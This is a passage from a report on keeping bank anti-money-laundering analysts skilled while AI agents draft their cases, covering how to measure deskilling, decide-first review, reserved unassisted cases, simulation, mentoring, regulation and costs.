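Even a large bank would struggle to detect a five-point fall, and a small one could detect only a much larger fall. With eight analysts and six cases each, the smallest fall a bank could reliably detect is from 80% to about 53%, before allowing for clustering. Small banks might do better to share cases and pool their results.

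These numbers are for all decisions together. A bank that mainly wants to know whether its analysts miss reportable cases needs 138 judgments on reportable cases alone, so it has to double the size of the test if half the cases are innocent. It should also choose its main measure in advance, because if it checks each of the six judgments separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be about 26%.

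It is better to prepare two sets of cases than to give all the analysts the same six, because one unusually hard case could lower scores for the whole round. Half the team takes set A in the first round and set B in the second, and the other half does the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the sets roughly cancels out. Testing the same people in both rounds also reduces the number of analysts needed, though some will leave between rounds.

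The test is much less precise for one person. An analyst who gets 16 of 20 cases right scores 80%, with a margin of about 18 points either way, so the bank can't confidently tell them apart from a colleague who scores 65%. A manager might use the score to start a conversation, but it is far too imprecise to justify promoting or dismissing anyone. In a similar exercise, described in The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, several people judge the same invented cases anonymously, because the aim is to assess the organisation. Fan likewise wants any system that links people's AI use to their test results kept out of high-stakes decisions about individuals.

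### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Analysts who trained before the agent get worse at investigating from one round to the next | Deskilling |
| Analysts who joined after the agent start low and improve more slowly than earlier recruits did | Never-skilling |
| Analysts investigate well from the records but miss the planted errors | Automation bias, or too little time to review |
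| Analysts are as accurate as before but slower | Mild deskilling, or unfamiliar search tools |
| Both groups score badly from the first round and don't change | Poor training or a bad test, not necessarily the agent |
| Scores fall equally in teams with and without the agent | Harder cases or a change in the bank, not the agent |
| Test scores hold steady while the override rate falls | Probably a better agent |

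Never-skilling is the hardest of these to establish. If analysts who trained before the agent score 80% and those who joined afterwards score 65%, the earlier group may just have more experience. Its weakest members may also have left years ago. A fair test would compare the newer analysts with how the earlier group performed after the same time in the job, but few banks will have a record of that. A bank that hasn't installed an agent can create such a record by testing its juniors now. A bank that is still rolling out its agent can delay it in some randomly chosen teams, then compare recruits who joined at the same time with and without the agent.

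Giving both groups the same cases avoids the problem Margondai and colleagues raise about changing patients in the Polish colonoscopy study, but it doesn't control for differences between the analysts. Fan suggests looking for a dose-response pattern, which here would mean that the analysts who build the fewest cases themselves lose the most skill. That pattern would strengthen the evidence that the agent erodes skill, although it could also appear because managers give the weakest analysts the most drafts to approve.

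## Choosing work and training that keep skill

A bank can ask analysts to decide before they see a draft, change what the agent shows them, have them work some cases without it, or train them separately. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on money laundering investigators. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments with students and online volunteers, and many of those experiments measured whether people made better decisions but not whether they learned anything.

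### Deciding before seeing the draft

In decide-first review, the analyst reads the alert and the raw records, then writes down at least two explanations, the record that would best distinguish between them, and a provisional decision. The software saves this note before it shows the agent's draft. If the note takes 20 minutes and the case would otherwise take two hours, the procedure adds about 17% to the time.

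*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known experiment on this. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced an obstacle. People with no AI picked it 49% of the time, so the obstacles prevented less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

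Across all the questions, the obstacles made no clear difference to accuracy. Deciding first did no better than a 30-second wait. People found the systems with obstacles more complex, and the benefit went mostly to those who enjoy hard thinking. In another experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three obstacles of this kind did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

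Deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation may not teach people much. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), 268 people chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions, and people got help only on the second. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they answered that question better. But by the third question, they had closed only about 12% of the gap between their first score and a perfect one. For facts where they had only been told whether their answer was right, the figure was 16%, which isn't reliably different.

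People learned much more, 35%, when they got a verdict on their answer and a one-line explanation. The AI's explanations were just as accurate, but people didn't know whether to believe them. A bank that wants analysts to learn from decide-first review should therefore have someone tell them afterwards which judgment was better, at least on a sample of cases.

The procedure can also make people stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. This stubbornness helps when a draft wrongly closes a case, but it also leads people to reject a lot of good advice.

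Perhaps more often, the note will become a formality, a risk that *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) raises about all compulsory checks. An analyst with forty alerts to clear can type "possible structuring, need more information" every time. Requiring the note on one case in five and having a senior colleague read some of the notes would probably be better. That would add about 3% to the work.

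Rejecting a draft should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A bank that lets analysts approve a draft with one click but makes them write a page to reject it encourages them to approve.

Berger and colleagues propose a stricter version in which the person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties. Recombining the existing decisions this way gave correct answers 4.45 percentage points more often than when people took the AI's advice, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. A bank worried about wrong closures shouldn't settle disagreements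 by majority vote. If the analyst would escalate the garden furniture importer and the agent would close the case, a senior should go back to the records.

### Agents that leave out the conclusion

An agent could also gather evidence without recommending anything. In the importer's case, it might list the freight company's incorporation date beside its invoice dates, then leave the analyst to work out why the dates matter.

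Gajos and Mamykina tested something similar in a third experiment. People saw the AI's explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", but had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions than people without help and learned more. They closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 14% for facts where they had only been told right or wrong. A replication with new participants gave similar results. Giving an explanation without the answer is the most promising design for a bank that wants both speed and learning. However, the AI was always right, the researchers tested people within minutes, and those who enjoy hard thinking again benefited most.

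The design also leaves some judgments to the agent. An analyst who is given the incorporation date has to weigh it, but doesn't have to think of looking for it. If the agent asks "What payments would you expect an importer to make?", the analyst also practices noticing what is missing.

Experiments in schools suggest that questions and hints can prevent harm, though they don't always teach much. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in secondary-school mathematics. Students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss. But in a two-year trial, a tutor designed to coach students produced only small gains, no bigger than those from ordinary practice software.

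People may also stop cooperating. In a small study that Richardson and colleagues cite, most users of a chatbot that taught by asking questions lost interest, and they did worse on an immediate test than users of one that simply answered. An analyst with a queue to clear has more reason to lose patience. If a case takes four hours without the agent and two with it, and the questions add an hour, they take as much time overall as doing half of all cases without the agent.

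### Showing analysts how they use the agent

A simpler option is to leave the agent as it is and show people how much of the work they are giving it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried this with 704 British adults practising fractions. Most had an AI assistant that offered guidance but gave the full answer if they asked for it. After each exercise, some saw a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next, along with a chart showing whether they or the assistant had done most of the work. Everyone then took a test without the assistant.

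People who got the notes asked for the full answer on about 12% of exercises, compared with 16% for those who didn't. They also scored higher on the test, at about 66% compared with 60%. The notes seemed to work mainly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without the notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with them.

The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers tested for an effect only in the direction they had predicted, and the 95% confidence interval for the test scores just includes no effect. People who had never had the assistant also scored 65%, so the notes may have removed a disadvantage without adding any skill.

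Maier and colleagues also gave some people ten points for a correct answer if they had used little or no help, but only one if they had asked for the full answer. These people used the assistant less and found the work harder, but scored no better on the test. This is a reason to be wary of paying analysts a bonus for ignoring the agent.

A bank could adapt the notes at little cost, since its case system already logs what people open. A monthly note to an analyst might read, "You approved 38 of your last 40 drafts without opening any record that the draft didn't cite." The note should probably go only to the analyst, because if a manager set a target for opening records, analysts would open them just to meet it.

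### Reserving some cases

The most direct remedy is to have analysts do some real cases without the agent's help. The bank picks these cases at random before anyone sees a draft. The agent still drafts each case, but the system hides the draft until the analyst has made a decision. If the analyst's decision differs from the draft, a senior colleague decides. This protects the bank if the analyst makes a mistake that the agent avoided.

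Suppose a case takes four hours alone and two with the agent. If analysts do a share *s* of their cases alone:

average hours per case = 4*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 + 2*s*

An analyst who does one in ten cases alone averages 2.2 hours per case instead of 2.0 and keeps 90% of the time saved. A beginner who does half their cases alone averages 3.0 hours and keeps 50%. The table assumes an analyst has 1,600 hours a year for casework.

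| Share done alone | Average hours per case | Time saving kept | Cases a year | Cases done alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 100% | 800 | 0 |
| One in ten | 2.2 | 90% | 727 | 73 |
| Half | 3.0 | 50% | 533 | 267 |
| All | 4.0 | 0% | 400 | 400 |

In a team of 20 with four beginners, output would fall 14%, from 16,000 cases a year to about 13,800. Without the agent, the team would finish 8,000.

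Having analysts work one routine case in ten without the agent keeps 90% of the time saved, but that figure can obscure how much the average time per case rises. Suppose a routine case takes an analyst two hours alone, or 24 minutes when approving a draft. Working one in ten alone raises the average from 24 minutes to about 34, an increase of 40%. The faster analysts work with the agent, the larger this percentage increase becomes, and the more tempted their manager will be to cancel the reserved cases.

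Doctors have proposed the same remedy. In a letter responding to the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. No one seems to have tested how much practice is enough. The pilots' results suggest that recent practice matters, but the figure of one case in ten is a guess.

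Reserved cases also don't give people much practice with rare crimes. If one case in 200 involves false invoices, an analyst who does 73 cases a year alone will see one about every three years. Even a beginner who does 267 a year will see only one or two annually.

### Simulated cases with known outcomes

Simulation can supply the rare cases. A senior investigator chooses an old case or invents one, hides the outcome and gives analysts the raw records. Each analyst investigates, records a decision and then gets the answer with an explanation. People learned most from this kind of feedback in the nutrition experiments, and real casework seldom provides it.

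If a training case takes 20 hours to build and 30 analysts each spend four hours on it, the total is about 4.7 hours per analyst. One case a month would take about 3.5% of an analyst's working year. Banks could share the work of building the cases.

Other professions provide fairly good evidence that simulation teaches people something. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulation in training for health workers and found that, compared with no training, it produced large gains in knowledge and skill and moderate benefits for patients. This doesn't show that simulation is better than an equal amount of real work.

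Analysts can learn the wrong lesson from a badly chosen set of training cases. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) discusses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. The later test of their learning used only cases where the right answer was "positive", so students could score well just by saying "positive" more often. If every training case at a bank ends in a SAR, analysts may learn to report everyone. A good set also includes cases that look suspicious but are legitimate, such as an importer with odd paperwork.

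The bank also has to keep replacing the cases, because analysts who have worked on the freight company case, or heard about it from colleagues, will already know about the incorporation date.

### Working with a senior and rotating through complex cases

Paired work restores the conversation that used to start when a junior's narrative was returned. The junior investigates and explains the case aloud, while the senior asks what else could account for the facts and what is missing. The senior gives an opinion only at the end. At an hour a week for 44 weeks, each junior needs 44 hours of a senior's time a year. Six juniors would need about a sixth of one senior's casework time.

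There is little experimental evidence on expert teaching with and without software. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 trainee radiologists learning to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those taught face to face by an expert scored 54, those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52, and those who studied alone scored 38. Software may therefore be able to do some of the teaching, which matters to a bank that is short of senior investigators. But the trial, with an average of four people per group, is too small to show whether experts and software teach equally well.

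Pairing works badly when the senior investigator just gives the junior the answer, and it also passes on the senior's mistakes. Sessions are easy to cancel once the senior no longer needs the junior's help, as happened in robotic surgery. Putting the junior's name on part of the case makes the sessions harder to skip.

Rotation lets juniors work on complex cases before they are ready to run one. For example, a second-year analyst might spend two weeks each quarter with the trade finance or correspondent banking team and trace one set of payments from start to finish. The senior might spend five hours a week explaining things during those weeks, or 40 hours a year for each junior.

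There seems to be no trial of rotation among investigators, but an experiment that Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork published in 2008 offers some support for it. They showed people paintings by several artists, then asked who had painted some new ones. People did better after seeing the artists mixed together than after seeing each artist's work in a block, although most thought that blocks had worked at least as well. Analysts who see mixed typologies may similarly learn to tell them apart. Rotation achieves little if the complex team also relies on AI drafts and the visiting analyst spends two weeks reading them.

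### Feedback from law enforcement

An analyst whose SAR helps the police should hear about it. The bank can record who worked on each report and pass any response on to them at almost no cost, but American banks rarely get a response.

Firms in Europe may get more feedback under Directive 2024/1640, which EU countries generally have to implement by July 2027. It requires financial intelligence units to give feedback on suspicion reports at least once a year. But a unit can address the feedback to a group of firms, in which case an individual analyst will learn little from it.

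When the police or a court ask about a customer, the bank could check whether an analyst recently closed an alert on that customer and, if so, ask the analyst to look at the case again. This is one of the few ways to learn from a wrong closure. These inquiries will mostly reveal criminals the police already knew about, and some may concern innocent customers, so the bank should treat an inquiry as a reason to review the case and not count it against the analyst. Secrecy rules also limit what the bank can pass on.

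### Why beginners and experienced investigators need different treatment

An experienced investigator already knows what an importer's account should look like and needs enough practice to remember it. A beginner has to learn it first, which takes more cases and more help. Finished examples also help beginners more than they help experienced investigators.

The benefit also lasts longer for a beginner. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person. It can show facts the person already knows how to use, which gives better decisions today, or more informative ones that the person will misuse until they learn. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the stronger the case for teaching the person to use the more informative facts. This is theory, but it fits the idea that teaching is worth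 more for a new graduate than for an investigator who retires next year.

The bank should assign unassisted cases to beginners rather than ask for volunteers, because if practice is optional, the people who need it most will probably do the least. In the fractions experiment, people with less confidence asked for full answers more often. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students learning to write proofs also used the AI more if they doubted their ability. Students who sent its chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam, though the AI may not have caused the lower scores, since weaker students may simply need more help.

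### A proposed sequence for each

The following plan for a new analyst is a proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the dates are guesses.

| Months | Cases done alone | Other cases | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | All, starting with simple ones | None | Study finished cases, some with mistakes; an hour a week with a senior |
| 4–12 | Half | Agent gives evidence but no conclusion | A simulated case every month; an hour a week with a senior |
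| 13–18 | Half, including parts of complex cases | Full drafts, with decide-first review | Two weeks each quarter with a complex team; a simulated case every month |
| 19–24 | A quarter | Full drafts, with decide-first review on one in five | Drafts with planted errors; helping a newer analyst |

If the number of cases is the same each month, the analyst does half of them alone over the two years. This still keeps half of the time that AI drafting would save. But a beginner may well need six hours for a case that takes an experienced colleague four, so each unassisted case would take four hours longer than an assisted one, instead of two.

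The analyst should move to the next stage after doing well on unassisted tests, even if that takes longer than planned. Full AI drafts come late in the training because a reviewer who has built a few hundred cases can compare the drafts with them. A bank that needs every new analyst to clear alerts from the first week can't follow this plan, and should admit that it is hiring reviewers and will need to find its investigators elsewhere.

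For an experienced investigator, the proposal is much lighter:

1. Take an unassisted test as soon as possible, ideally before the agent arrives, so that there is something to compare later results with.
2. Do one case in ten alone, chosen at random.
3. Each quarter, do a simulated case on a typology that hasn't come up for a year. Four of these take about 1% of the year's casework time.
4. Resolve disagreements between juniors and the agent from the original records. This is useful practice, and juniors need the answers.
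5. After several months away from casework, or a clear fall in the team's test scores, do half of all cases alone for a month.

An investigator who builds complex cases from scratch every week can skip the reserved cases. Someone who has moved into management probably needs them most, especially if they are about to become the reporting officer.

### What supervisors, professional bodies and banks ask for

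No major supervisor appears to require investigators to practise without an agent. The closest guidance is general expectations about training, skills and human oversight, and not all are binding.

| Body | What it has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), UK | Said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI; its Financial Crime Guide gives practical training with case studies and testing as an example of good practice | Policy statement and guidance |
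| FinCEN, US | Said with the banking regulators in October 2025 that banks needn't document a decision not to file a SAR; proposed new programme rules in April 2026 | Clarification of existing rules, and a proposal |
| Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), EU | Began work in July 2025 and is preparing detailed standards to accompany the regulation that applies from July 2027 | Technical standards bind banks once adopted; guidelines are softer |
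| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for AI risk, which cover human oversight and whether firms have the capability to use AI | Proposed guidelines |
| ACAMS, a professional body for financial crime specialists | Tests candidates for its main certificate with multiple-choice questions and requires continuing education | Voluntary qualification, though employers often ask for it |

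FinCEN's 2025 clarification spares banks a lot of paperwork, but it may also unintentionally remove a useful check on the analyst's own reasoning. A bank that stops writing up case closures should still have its beginners write up theirs.

The FCA's guidance is probably the most useful of these to a training manager, because a simulated case satisfies it directly. A multiple-choice exam can test whether someone knows what false invoicing is, but not whether they would look up the freight company.

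*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored reviewers missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. In August, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026) reported that Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, had called on companies to find new ways of combining apprenticeships with AI. No bank appears to have published a reserved share of cases or results from one.

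Vendors who claim that their agents help junior staff don't appear to have published tests of how well those staff investigate after the agent is turned off. Before signing a contract, a bank could ask for such a test and for software that can hide the agent's draft until the analyst has made a decision.

### Whether the practice is worth its cost

A finance director could reasonably object that these measures would certainly cost money, while their benefit is unproven. The reserved cases alone would cut the invented team's output by 14%, so the bank would need about three more analysts to clear the same work, and no trial shows that reserving cases would preserve skill. The Norwegian endoscopists lost no measurable skill after using AI, and the bank might get more from spending the money on a better agent.

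This is a good argument against making every analyst follow every remedy, but it is weaker against reserved cases, because they also test the agent. Reinvestigating a case that someone has already approved takes four extra hours. Doing a case alone the first time takes only two hours more than doing it with the agent, and comparing the result with the agent's hidden draft provides much the same check. A bank that needs to know how often its agent is wrong has to do some of this checking anyway.

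The objection is also stronger for experienced investigators than for beginners. If a bank waits for proof and its experienced investigators get rusty, they can probably recover with practice, as the accountants at AccComp did, but juniors who never learned to investigate have no skill to recover.

The bank can limit the cost by first reserving cases only for beginners and a few randomly chosen teams of experienced investigators. If, after two years, those teams are no better than other experienced teams at investigating without the agent, the bank can cut their reserved cases to the number needed to check the agent.
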